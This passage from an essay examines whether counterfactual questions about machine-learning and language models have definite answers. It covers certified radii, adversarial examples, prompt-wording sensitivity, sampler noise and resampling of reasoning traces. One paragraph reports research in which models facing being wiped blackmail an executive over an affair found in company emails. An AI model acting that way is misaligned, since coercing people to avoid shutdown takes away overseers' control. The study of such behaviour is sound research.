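| Number of features changed | A tie between savings up by 10 or more and income up by 20 or more |

The bank's rule is the same in every row. The second and third rows differ only in how much savings vary among the people used to calculate the spread. If the bank calculates the spreads from its own customers, the nearest change for this applicant can depend on who those customers are, even when she and the rule stay the same.

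The size of a change could be measured by how hard it is for the applicant to make. Asher and colleagues compare two people with incomes of €50,000, one starting a promising career and the other retired on a fixed income. For the retiree, any rise in income is a very large change. A measure based on effort seems right for advice, but it would be an odd way to describe the bank's rule, which treats the two people identically.

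The example also shows how a nearest change can fail to exist. Suppose the score must be strictly greater than 10. Raising savings by 10 is no longer enough. Raising them by 10.1 is, but 10.01 is nearer and 10.001 is nearer still, so no sufficient raise is the smallest, as with Lewis's line longer than an inch. In practice, money comes in whole cents, so there is a smallest change, which under the first measure in the table is a total of $10,000.01.

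Ties remain even when amounts are in whole cents. For the applicant, saving $10,000.01 more is as near a change as saving $10,000 more and earning one cent more. With the spreads of 20 and 10, the extra income plus twice the extra savings must now total $20,000.01, and all 1,000,001 whole-cent combinations that reach this total tie for nearest.

Text works the same way. A prompt is a sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, and the number of tokens that differ between two prompts is a whole number, so if any edit flips the answer, some edit does it with the fewest changes. But a 100-token prompt with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about five million versions that differ from it in exactly one token. If 300 of them flip the answer, all 300 tie for nearest. A finer measure, such as one based on similarity in word meaning, might break the tie, but somebody would have to choose that measure too.

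### Gradients and certified radii

Researchers often can't search all the alternatives, so they study how quickly a model's score changes around the actual input. This is called sensitivity analysis, and it usually relies on the gradient, which lists the score's slope for each feature. At the applicant's position the slope is 1/10 for income and 1/5 for savings, so an extra dollar of savings raises the score twice as much as an extra dollar of income. The gradient has to be taken from the score because the decision itself has a slope of zero everywhere except at the boundary, where it jumps.

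For a score *g* and a change *δ*, the first-order Taylor expansion is

$$g(x + \delta) = g(x) + \nabla g(x) \cdot \delta + \text{remainder}$$

The remainder is zero for the bank's rule because the rule is linear. Now suppose the bank counts savings only up to 20. The applicant has 15, so the slopes at her position are the same as before, and they imply that 10 more in savings would get her the loan. But her score would stop at 9 however much she saved, so she would need at least 10 more in income as well. A neural network can reproduce this cap exactly with a ReLU, a common component that replaces negative numbers with zero. The gradient is correct at the point where it is measured, but it may be a poor guide to a change of a few thousand dollars.

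Words pose a further problem, since there is no such thing as a tiny step from one word to the next. Liu and Chu work instead with **h**, the vector of numbers that represents a prompt inside the network. For two prompts with the same meaning, dropping the remainder leads to

$$|\Delta \log \pi(y)| \lesssim \|\nabla_{\mathbf{h}} \log \pi(y \mid \mathbf{h}_0)\| \cdot \|\Delta \mathbf{h}\|$$

where π(*y*) is the probability of the next token *y*. If the right-hand side were close to zero, the two wordings would have to give nearly the same probability. In Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, answering school science questions, the distance between the two representations grew from almost nothing in the early layers to about 70 in the later ones, so the limit never became small enough to guarantee that. Without the remainder it isn't a strict limit anyway, least of all at such distances, and a large value allows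 the answers to differ without implying that they do. More persuasive is an experiment in which Liu and Chu forced the two representations to match at one layer. The model's sensitivity to wording consistently fell.

A guarantee has to cover the slopes everywhere in a region. If the combined slope never exceeds *K*, and the score is *m* short of the boundary, then no change smaller than the certified radius *r* = *m*/*K* can flip the answer. The applicant is 2 points short, and the combined slope is √(0.1² + 0.2²), or about 0.224, so the radius is about 8.9. This equals the straight-line distance to her nearest flip. With the cap on savings, the slope still never exceeds 0.224, so the radius of 8.9 remains valid. But the nearest flip is now 11.2 away, at 10 more in income and 5 more in savings, so a valid certified radius can be well below the distance to the nearest flip.

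Once we have a distance measure, "no change smaller than 8.9 would have altered the decision" is a determinate claim, even if several decision-altering changes tie for smallest or there is no smallest one. It is therefore safer to assert than "the smallest change is such-and-such".

For small networks, researchers can sometimes find the nearest input that changes the answer, using a method described in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). They write the network's weights and the input as a system of constraints and ask a solver whether any input within a given radius changes the answer. They then shrink the radius until the solver shows that no such input remains. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) used this kind of verification to check a popular approximate search, whose results were often within 6.6 to 13 per cent of the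 true minimum distance. The solver is slow and does not scale to large networks. Verification remains an active field, with eight teams competing on 25 benchmarks in a recent competition, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues' *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025).

Larger networks need a different approach. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to an image many times and take the class that the network returns most often. For 49 per cent of the images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the resulting classifier was right and provably kept its answer under every change with a straight-line size below 0.5. A change of 0.5 to a single colour value of one pixel would be about half that value's range. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier,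 and the original network may behave differently on the same image.

For text, *CluCERT* (2025) defines the certified radius as a number of words, *d*. The prediction stays the same whichever *d* words one replaces, and whatever one replaces them with. This guarantee may be too strong to be desirable. Replacing "denies" with "reports" in "the patient denies chest pain" changes only one word, but a good model should be free to change its answer. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) has the more modest aim of covering ordinary variation. It certifies performance on altered versions of a prompt up to a failure ratio of 0.1, so some versions may fail. Before further treatment, the language models it tested still qualified only for certain tasks and to a limited extent.

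### Why the nearest flip often explains nothing

An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that people may not notice, but on which a network confidently gives a wrong answer. Browne and Swift (2020) point out in *Semantics and explanation* that finding one is formally the same problem as finding a counterfactual explanation. Both involve finding the input nearest to *x* that receives a different answer. Yet counterfactual explanations are supposed to make a network's decisions understandable, while adversarial examples are a standard demonstration of how baffling neural networks can be.

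Wachter and colleagues knew of the equivalence. One of their two replies was that research on adversarial examples used unsuitable distance measures, which favour tiny changes to very many pixels. Browne and Swift answer with a study in which changing a single pixel was enough, in most cases, to move a network to at least one other class. That change is as sparse as possible and visible to the eye, but it does nothing to explain why the network gave its first answer.

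Wachter and colleagues also replied that altered images do not come from the space of real images, and so are not possible worlds. But such images can still fool networks after being printed and photographed with a poor camera, and an attacker may plant them. Since these images can physically exist, it is hard to see why they should count as impossible.

Browne and Swift attribute the difference to what the features mean. Income and grade-point average mean something to the person who receives the explanation, unlike the redness of one pixel. They imagine an explanation based on a unit inside the network that responds to hubcaps: if its activation had been 0.87 rather than 0.32, the network would have labelled the picture "car" instead of "building". In 2020 they thought that most units did not have such clear meanings.

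This seems right as an account of why some counterfactuals are useful, but it doesn't make the others indeterminate. Changing one pixel really would have changed the network's label, and it may be the single smallest change that does so. An overseer might even find this useful as a sign that the network is unreliable on that picture.

Considering only realistic changes leaves the question open in much the same way as "older" did. Verma and colleagues collect the proposals for doing this into one formula, which extends the search Wachter and colleagues ran. It adds two penalties to the distance, one for changing many features and one for being unlike the training data, and it limits the search to a permitted set of inputs. Each addition is sensible, but each requires a further choice. Suppose that hardly any of the bank's customers earn 50 and have 25 in savings, while many earn 60 and have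 20. Both kinds of customer score 10. Raising savings by 10, which produces the rarer kind of customer, is the smaller change by the simple sum, 10 against 15. The more typical customer becomes the "nearest" only if the penalty for being unusual outweighs that difference of 5, and neither the bank's rule nor the data determines how large the penalty should be.

Researchers also disagree about whether the permitted set should include changes of sex or race. Chou and colleagues hold that a good counterfactual never changes such features, and regard "if you were a man, you would have got the loan" as a biased explanation. Verma and colleagues also exclude these features from recommendations, but note that if changing one alters the prediction, the model itself is biased. Whether to include them probably depends on the purpose of the explanation. Telling an applicant to change sex is useless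 as advice, but if she wants to contest the decision, a counterfactual that changes her sex may be the only useful one, and a search that holds sex fixed will never find it.

### How often rewording changes a language model's answer

Realistic alternative inputs are easy to produce for language models, because there are many ordinary ways of asking the same question. Most studies of these rewordings use questions as people actually ask them rather than counterfactuals. They are still relevant, because "if his blood pressure had been 128" covers all the ordinary ways of telling the model that it was 128. If the model's answers differ between these wordings, the counterfactual has no single answer until someone picks a wording.

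Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions. They had a language model paraphrase each question, discarded paraphrases that were too close to the original wording, and ran two automatic checks that the meaning was the same. The models answered without random sampling. Average accuracy usually moved by no more than 5 percentage points, but individual answers were much less stable. The results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, include these:

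| Model | Change in accuracy (points) | Original answer graded differently from the majority of rewordings | Wordings of one question graded differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 0.0 | 23% | 39% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0 | 17% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | −0.3 | 16% | 28% |
| Qwen 3 32B | −2.8 | 14% | 26% |
| GPT-4.1 | −1.2 | 9% | 21% |

The change in accuracy compares the original wording with the majority verdict over all wordings. It can be zero even when many answers change, because answers that become incorrect can cancel out those that become correct. The grades were "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted", so two different wrong answers counted as agreement, which understates how often answers changed. Some paraphrases may have changed the meaning, which would overstate it. Human annotators checked about 1,250 pairs, with agreement of 92 to 98 per cent, and a stricter automatic check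 left the conclusions unchanged. Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were more consistent, but neither size nor reasoning eliminated the inconsistency.

Layout can matter even more than wording. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. Across 30 characters, accuracy on a broad knowledge test varied by 18 to 29 percentage points in three open models. GPT-4o scored 79 per cent with "@" and 33 per cent with "?". A version of Llama nearly nine times larger was no more robust than the smaller one.

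Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, gave 12 open models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 set-ups that a careful evaluator might use. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored anywhere from 31 to 89 per cent. On average, 85 per cent of the answers that a model got right in the standard set-up were wrong in at least one of the others. Much of this came from changing the method of reading off an answer, which arguably changes the question rather than its wording. Shuffling the options is more clearly a small change, and it also affected the results. Average accuracy was about 75 per cent in the standard set-up, but the models got only 60 per cent of the questions right under all six orders. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), which collected 140,000 answers from four models under five output formats, found sharp differences in how fragile the models were.

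Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the measured sensitivity is an artefact of scoring, because a rigid program may mark a correct answer wrong when the model phrases it unexpectedly. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. On one science test, the accuracy of Gemma 2 had a standard deviation of 0.28 across templates under this traditional scoring and 0.005 when another language model judged the answers. This is a serious objection to claims about average performance, but for some questions the verdict still depended on the template. When people judged a sample of the answers, all 12 templates led to the same verdict for only 73 per cent of questions, and for 52 per cent in a set of very hard science questions.

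Newer models appear steadier, at least on some tasks. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two defensible options. They reworded only the phrases that carried the ethical considerations. However heavy the rewording, the models departed from their usual choice less than 9 per cent of the time on average, compared with 3 per cent when the text was unchanged, and the difference was not statistically significant. The rate rose sharply when the researchers reversed the content, for example by making the patient prefer the other treatment. The rewording was narrower than in Faghih and colleagues' study, so the two results do not conflict.

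*Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) also found both models highly consistent across 30 repeats and five reformulations of questions about bird flu. But it measured how similar the answers were in meaning, and two long answers can be very similar overall while giving opposite advice on one point.

Testing a counterfactual requires separating the effect of the supposed change from the effect of rewording. *Framing Matters* (2026) used the rate at which answers flipped under plain paraphrase as a baseline. Across six model families, retelling a situation in value-laden terms flipped answers about 21 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, while retelling it more vividly flipped them no more often. The clinician could similarly try both 135 and 128 in a range of wordings. If the prediction changes between the two figures in almost all of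 them, the change in blood pressure is responsible. The results will probably be less consistent near the decision boundary, where the 50 rewordings tried by Mayne and colleagues produced conflicting predictions.

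## When outputs are sampled, is there a fact about what the model would have said?

If a system always picks the highest-scoring token, an exact prompt has only one answer. But many systems sample tokens at random, so the same prompt can get different replies. Suppose the clinician's model gives "high" a probability of 73 per cent for the 60-year-old with a blood pressure of 135, and it answers "high". She asks what the reply would have been at 110. If the probability of "high" at 110 is 50 per cent, about half of all replies to that prompt would be "high", which is as definite as any claim about the network. But she asked about the one reply she received, and the two probabilities do not determine whether that reply would have been different.

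### Pearl's three levels

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) applies Judea Pearl's three levels of causal questions to language models. Association is about which things occur together. In a log of past conversations, the model may have answered "high" less often for patients with lower blood pressure, but those patients may also have been younger. Intervention is about what happens when someone changes one thing. The clinician sets the pressure to 110, leaves the rest of the prompt alone, runs the model many times and counts the answers. Counterfactual questions are about a particular past event: given that the model answered "high" at 135, what would that reply have been at 110?

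Without a random draw, the second and third levels give the same answer, because every run of the altered prompt produces the same reply. When outputs are sampled, the answers can differ, and answering a question at the third level takes more information than answering one at the second.

Pearl's tool for the third level is a structural causal model, a set of equations in which each variable depends on its direct causes and on a noise term of its own:

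$$V_i = f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, U_i)$$

Here PA<sub>*i*</sub> stands for the direct causes of *V<sub>i</sub>*, and *U<sub>i</sub>* for the noise. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, write the production of one token as two such equations:

$$D_t = f_D(S_{t-1}), \qquad T_t = f_T(D_t, U_t)$$

The network *f<sub>D</sub>* turns the text so far, *S<sub>t−1</sub>*, into probabilities *D<sub>t</sub>* for the next token. The sampler *f<sub>T</sub>* then uses these probabilities and random noise to pick the token. To answer a counterfactual question, one infers the noise from what happened, makes the change, and runs the equations again with the same noise. Keeping the noise is like keeping the result of Morgenbesser's coin toss while supposing you had bet differently.

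The weights fix *f<sub>D</sub>*, but the probabilities leave *f<sub>T</sub>* largely undetermined. They require only that, over many draws of the noise, each token comes up in proportion to its probability. Many rules meet this requirement, and they can differ in which token the same noise would have produced after a change.

### The Gumbel-max method

Ravfogel and colleagues choose one rule, the Gumbel-max trick. It adds a separate random number to each token's score and picks the token with the largest total:

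$$w_t = \arg\max_{w} \; \big[\ell_t(w) + U_t(w)\big]$$

Here *ℓ<sub>t</sub>*(*w*) is the score of token *w* at position *t*. The noise *U<sub>t</sub>*(*w*) has a Gumbel distribution and can be computed as −log(−log *u*), where *u* is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This noise makes each token win with exactly its softmax probability. All the randomness is now in the noise, so once the noise is known, the text is determined.

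For a text that already exists, the method works as follows:

1. Run the original model over the text and record the score of every token in the vocabulary at every position.
2. At each position, draw a value for the winning total, meaning the score plus noise of the token that actually appeared. Its distribution depends on all the scores together.
3. Draw a total for every other token from its own Gumbel distribution, cut off so that it stays below the winner's.
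4. Subtract the scores from the totals. What remains is a set of noise values that would have produced the observed text.
5. Change the prompt or the model, add the same noise to the new scores, and take the largest total at each position. Each chosen token joins the text before the network scores the next one. If the new text runs past the end of the old one, draw fresh noise.

The observed text doesn't reveal the noise exactly, because at each position the method has to infer tens of thousands of noise values from the winning token alone. Repeating steps 2 to 4 gives different noise each time, and possibly a different counterfactual text, so the result is normally a probability. Chatzi and colleagues avoid the inference by saving the state of the random number generator at every position while the model generates text. They can then regenerate the actual noise, which gives a single counterfactual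 text.

### Three tokens and three answers

Suppose only tokens A, B and C are possible. Their probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 under the original prompt, and 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 under an edited one. Given the original prompt, the model produced C. What is the chance that it would still have produced C if given the edited prompt?

For Gumbel-max, write *E* for −log *u*, so that each token's noise is −log *E*. Each *E* is positive, and the chance that it exceeds a number *x* is e<sup>−*x*</sup>. Token C beats token A when log *p<sub>C</sub>* − log *E<sub>C</sub>* is larger than log *p<sub>A</sub>* − log *E<sub>A</sub>*, which is the same as

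$$E_A > \frac{p_A}{p_C}\, E_C$$

Before the edit, C therefore wins if *E<sub>A</sub>* > 2*E<sub>C</sub>* and *E<sub>B</sub>* > *E<sub>C</sub>*. After it, C wins if *E<sub>A</sub>* > *E<sub>C</sub>* and *E<sub>B</sub>* > 2*E<sub>C</sub>*. To win both times, it needs both of the others to exceed 2*E<sub>C</sub>*. Adding up over all values *x* of *E<sub>C</sub>*,

$$P(\text{C before}) = \int_0^\infty e^{-x}\, e^{-2x}\, e^{-x}\, dx = \frac14, \qquad P(\text{C both times}) = \int_0^\infty e^{-x}\, e^{-2x}\, e^{-2x}\, dx = \frac15$$

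Given that C appeared, the chance that it would still have appeared after the edit is 1/5 divided by 1/4, or 0.8. The remaining 0.2 is the chance that B would have appeared instead. A could not have appeared, because C beat A before the edit and the edit only made A weaker.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a simpler method, the cumulative draw. The sampler lays the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, giving each a stretch as long as its probability. It then draws one number *u* and picks the token whose stretch contains it.

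With the tokens in the order A, B, C, token C covers the interval from 0.75 to 1 before the edit. Since C was sampled, *u* was in that interval. After the edit, A covers 0 to 0.25, B covers 0.25 to 0.75, and C still covers 0.75 to 1, so the same *u* is certain to give C.

If the tokens are ordered A, C, B, then C occupies 0.5 to 0.75 before the edit. The model sampled C, so *u* fell in that interval. After the edit, A occupies 0 to 0.25, C occupies 0.25 to 0.5 and B occupies 0.5 to 1, so the same *u* must give B instead of C.

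| How the second token is chosen | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max, same noise | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Cumulative draw, order A, B, C, same number | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cumulative draw, order A, C, B, same number | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Any of these samplers, fresh noise | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Over many runs, the two prompts will produce the outputs at rates of 50, 25 and 25 per cent before the edit and 25, 50 and 25 per cent after it, whichever sampler is used. The samplers differ only in what the other prompt would have produced on the same occasion, which nobody can observe from the outputs. Two structural models can give the same results for every intervention and still define different counterfactuals, and Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that this limitation applies to their own method.

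### Reasons for preferring one sampler

The case for Gumbel-max usually rests on a property called counterfactual stability. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) defines it this way: if one outcome occurred, a different outcome can replace it in the counterfactual only if the different outcome's probability was multiplied by a larger factor. The cumulative draw can break this rule. In the paper's example, four outcomes have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and a different action changes these to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Suppose the second outcome occurred. With the outcomes in numerical order, the same random number now selects the third, even though the third has become less likely and the second is as likely as before.

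Stability rules out that odd result, but it does not determine the answer in the three-token example. C's probability stayed the same and B's doubled, so the output can either switch to B or stay the same. The answers 0, 0.8 and 1 all satisfy the rule.

Ravfogel and colleagues offer another argument, based on a model of human choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. Suppose the sampler adds independent noise from one common distribution to every score and picks the option with the largest total. With more than two options, this produces the softmax probabilities only if the noise is Gumbel noise. The theorem singles out one sampler, but only if we already accept Thurstone's model, and Ravfogel and colleagues describe their reliance on that model as an appeal to precedent. A precedent from the study of human choice seems a weak reason to believe that a particular piece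 of software samples this way.

The choice matters less when there are only two possible answers. If "high" drops from 73 to 50 per cent for the clinician's patient, Gumbel-max and both cumulative orders give the same 68 per cent chance (0.5/0.73) that her reply would still have been "high". They agree because they all satisfy monotonicity, the assumption that an edit which makes "high" less likely never turns a "low" into a "high". The assumption is reasonable, but Oberst and Sontag point out that no data can test it. Without it, given the two probabilities, the chance could be anywhere from 32 to 68 per cent.

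### What shared noise shows about edits to a model

Ravfogel and colleagues used the method on OpenAI's GPT2-XL and Meta's LLaMA3-8b to examine edits meant to be local. They edited GPT2-XL with MEMIT, which alters a small part of the weights to change one fact. One edit changed the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome, and another changed koalas' home from Australia to New Zealand. They also tried steering, which shifts the numbers inside a network as it runs, and instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of following instructions.

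For each pair of models, they took the first five words of 500 random Wikipedia sentences, let the original model continue for up to 25 tokens, and generated the text that the altered model would have produced with the same noise. Almost none of the sentences were related to the edit, so a local edit should not have changed them. MEMIT changed them least, but the edit distance (the share of the text that must be inserted, deleted or replaced) was still 10 to 15 per cent. Instruction tuning could change the facts in a sentence. For example, LLaMA3 described the Egyptian Ahmed Hosny as a weightlifter, while the tuned version described him as a professional squash player.

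A second test used 75 sentences in which GPT2-XL had placed the Louvre in Paris. After the edit, 54.6 per cent of the counterfactual sentences placed it in Rome and the rest still placed it in Paris. Other details changed too. For example, a sentence in which Bernard le Gendre founded the Louvre in Paris in 1308 became one in which Pope Hadrian founded it in Rome in 1108.

Whether an edit has side effects doesn't depend on the choice of Gumbel noise. If an edit left every probability unchanged, any sampler given the same noise would reproduce the text exactly, so a changed sentence proves that some probabilities changed. The size of the difference depends on the sampler. Chatzi and colleagues replaced single tokens in replies from Llama 3 8B and regenerated the rest with the same noise. The new text differed more from the original under a cumulative draw than under Gumbel-max. Small changes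 also build up, because each new token alters the scores for the next.

The 45.4 per cent is a poor measure of how often the edit failed. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that a Gumbel-max counterfactual always raises the probability of the token that actually appeared, as in the example above, where C rose from 0.25 to 0.8. The noise in those 75 sentences had already favoured Paris, so the edited model would probably name Paris less often in fresh runs.

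Chatzi and colleagues give a case where shared noise reveals more. They asked Llama 3 8B for census records of fictional people. The men and women it generated had the same median income. When they changed a person's sex in the record and regenerated the rest with the same noise, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. One could also detect the average effect by changing the sex and generating many records with fresh noise. Only the claim about what each person's income would have been depends on the sampler.

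### The sampler in the actual program

In medicine nobody knows the mechanism that turns a patient's condition into survival or death, but a language model's sampler is code that someone can read. Hydari and Iqbal describe how software normally gets its randomness from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic procedure whose output looks random. Until the generator's state is fixed, the reply is a sample from a distribution. Fixing that state, along with the weights, the prompt, the settings and the details of the arithmetic, determines the reply. The clinician's question doesn't specify the generator's state, but an operator who logged it could in principle supply it.

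With that detail, her question has one answer, but the answer may not mean much. If the program uses a cumulative draw, the reply depends on the order in which the tokens happen to be listed in the vocabulary. A model with the same weights and a rearranged list would give every reply with the same probability, but its counterfactuals could differ, as the orders A, B, C and A, C, B showed. The order is a detail of the program that has very little to do with why the model favoured one answer.

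It is also unclear what "the same noise" means when an edit changes the text's length or starts partway through a reply. Chatzi and colleagues note that reusing the seed is not enough. Suppose a model has written "My favorite color is blue", and someone changes "blue" to "purple" and lets the model continue. If the generator restarts from its seed, the draw first used to pick "My" is now used to pick the word after "purple". Chatzi and colleagues sensibly align the draws by position in the reply, but an inserted word would still shift every later word to a different draw.

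The condition "if his blood pressure had been 110" may not specify whether the random number generator's state stays the same, and on a busy server the state might have been different for a different request. The clinician can stipulate the original state, but that gives her a definite answer to a narrower question than the one she asked.

For some purposes, it is enough to stipulate the noise. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) compares two models, such as a small and a large version of Llama, by feeding them the same noise. The comparison doesn't assume that the larger model "would have" received that noise on some real occasion, because the shared noise is part of the experimental design.

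### Why temperature zero is not a way out

At temperature 0 the model doesn't sample, so the question about the noise doesn't arise. But temperature 0 can hide how close the probabilities of two answers were. If the clinician received her reply at temperature 1 and reruns the prompts at 0, she is also testing a differently configured system. Suppose the model gives "low" a probability of 51 per cent for the prompt with 110. At temperature 0 the reply changes from "high" to "low", even though 49 per cent of replies at temperature 1 would still have been "high".

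Temperature 0 does not guarantee the same reply twice either. Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba. It received 80 distinct replies, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words giving Feynman's date of birth. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The other differences arose later in the replies.

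The cause is the rounding described earlier. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) comes to 0.1. When the server has many requests in a batch, each core of the chip can add up a whole list of the network's numbers, but when it has few, the software may split one list among several cores and then combine the partial sums, which changes the order of addition. The resulting differences in the scores are tiny, but if two tokens are almost level, they can change which token scores highest, and every later token is then computed from a different text.

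The variation comes from other people's requests in the same batch, which the user neither sees nor controls. Thinking Machines rejects the explanation that it comes from the chip's parallel cores finishing in an unpredictable order, because the network's calculation gives identical results whenever the whole batch is identical. *LLM-42* (2026) also traces the variation to the way servers group requests as they arrive.

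The fix is to make the order of addition independent of the batch. Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip, so that they split the lists the same way whatever the batch size. All 1,000 replies were then identical, but the new kernels were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 replies took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 after improvements. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), the software that companies use to run models has begun to adopt such kernels, but a user of a hosted model often can't tell whether a particular service uses them.

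Rounding affects sampled replies as well. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that token probabilities vary across batch sizes and chips, negligibly when they are near 0 or 1 but significantly when they are between 0.2 and 0.8. So, strictly, even the distribution of replies to an altered prompt is definite only once the set-up, including batch size and chip, is specified.

This matters for anyone who tests a counterfactual by running a hosted model once with 135 and once with 110, because the batch may be the cause if the two replies differ. Sending the unchanged prompt several times shows how often the reply varies without any edit. With agents, which are models that use tools such as search and code execution, reruns can differ in more ways. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-support agent in which one different token can lead to a different action, such as issuing a refund or passing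 the case to a person. The tools may also return different data from one run to the next, so a fair rerun needs recorded tool results as well as a fixed seed.

### Resampling and reporting frequencies

One can run the altered prompt many times and report how often each answer appears, instead of asking what the single reply would have been. This gives the graded kind of counterfactual that Hájek recommends, such as "if the pressure had been 110, there would have been a 50 per cent chance of 'high'". The network computes this chance, so nobody has to guess it. If the true rate is 50 per cent, the observed rate will usually fall within about 10 percentage points of it with 100 runs, and within about 14 with 50 runs.

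Researchers now use resampling to study reasoning traces, the text that some models write before giving an answer. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that a single trace is not enough to support claims about causes, because the model could have written many others. To measure the effect of a sentence, they keep the text before it, generate the rest of the trace many times with and without the sentence, and compare the answers.

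Without further precautions, the new text often contains the same sentence again. *Thought Anchors* (2025) therefore counts only the runs in which the replacement *T* differs in meaning from the original sentence *S*:

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

Here *p*(*A*) is the distribution of final answers with *S* in place, and *p*(*A′* | …) is the distribution with a different sentence there. D<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two are and is zero when they are identical. Even when *S* is replaced, the same idea may appear a few sentences later, so Macar and colleagues resample until the idea is absent from the whole trace and count the attempts.

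Macar and colleagues applied the method to a scenario in which a company plans to wipe an AI assistant that has found evidence of an executive's affair in company emails. For each of four models, they collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail and ran 100 continuations per sentence. Sentences about the model's survival disappeared after one to four attempts to remove them, and their absence barely changed the rate of blackmail, with a divergence of roughly 0.001 to 0.003. Removing sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. A reader of one trace might have concluded that self-preservation caused the blackmail. The result covers one scenario, and the researchers don't claim that it settles whether self-preservation plays a part inside the models.

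The choice of replacement matters too. Inserting handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail or whistleblowing had effects clustered near zero. Replacements with similar meaning that the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour entirely. One likely reason is that a handwritten sentence can clash with the surrounding text, so the model ignores it or soon overrides it. In philosophers' terms, the model's own alternative gives a closer possible world than an experimenter's does.

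Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, ran 50 continuations from each step of mathematical reasoning by small Qwen3 models to measure how much the step changed the chance of reaching the model's original final answer. In one geometry problem, two steps read almost alike. The first, about whether the model had misread the set-up, made no difference to the chance. The later one, about whether it had misplaced point A, raised the chance from about 52 to 94 per cent. Steps that changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points were rare, making up under 2 per cent of steps in one main set of problems, and other language models that read the traces were poor at finding them.

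This measure compares a step with what the model would typically have written in its place, so it doesn't show what would have happened without the step, which is the question of necessity. Du and colleagues give the example of a strong model working out a logical expression. One step computes a part that the answer requires, so a wrong result there might have led to a wrong answer. But if the model gets that part right on every run, the step doesn't change the answer's probability and scores zero. Anyone who reports a frequency therefore has to say what the alternative was.

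Compute is another limit. A long trace can have more than 1,000 steps, so sampling 50 continuations from each takes over 50,000 runs for one answer. Macar and colleagues consider their version better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it works.

When one reply is very likely after the change, the probabilities can nearly settle what the model would have said in a single case. Suppose the model replies with one word. At a pressure of 135 it says "high" 73 per cent of the time, and at some much lower pressure it says "low" 99 per cent of the time. Whatever the sampler, only 1 per cent of the noise produces a reply other than "low" at the lower pressure. Even if all of that noise produces "high" at 135, the chance that a clinician who was told "high" would not have been told "low" is 0.01/0.73, or 1.4 per cent. The clinician can then say that the reply would almost certainly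 have been "low", without knowing anything about the noise. The argument fails if the original reply was very unlikely, and it gives only a wide range when the new probability is near one half.

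## Is there a fact about what the model would have become under slightly different training?

The clinician's questions so far have held the model's weights fixed. Suppose she now learns that the training text included some outdated heart guidelines, and asks whether the model would still have answered "high" if the developers had left them out. People ask similar questions about a model's opinions, such as whether it would still favour a political party if it had been trained on fewer of that party's speeches. In each case the answer depends on a training run that never took place.

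Researchers call the attempt to answer such questions training data attribution. Its basic quantity is influence, the change in a measured behaviour when an example leaves the training set. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write it as

$$\mathrm{Inf}(z) = m(\theta(D)) - m(\theta(D \setminus z))$$

Here *D* is the training set, *z* is the example, θ(*D*) stands for the weights that training on *D* produces, and *m* is the measurement, such as the probability of "high" for the 60-year-old or a score on a questionnaire about political values. Removing a group of examples works the same way. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) treats retraining without the examples, under the same procedure, as the natural ground truth. Retraining for every document that someone asks about would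 take far too much computation, so most research tries to estimate the result instead.

The notation θ(*D*) implies that each training set produces one set of weights. In real training, the weights also depend on the seed, which causes much of the difficulty.

### The influence function

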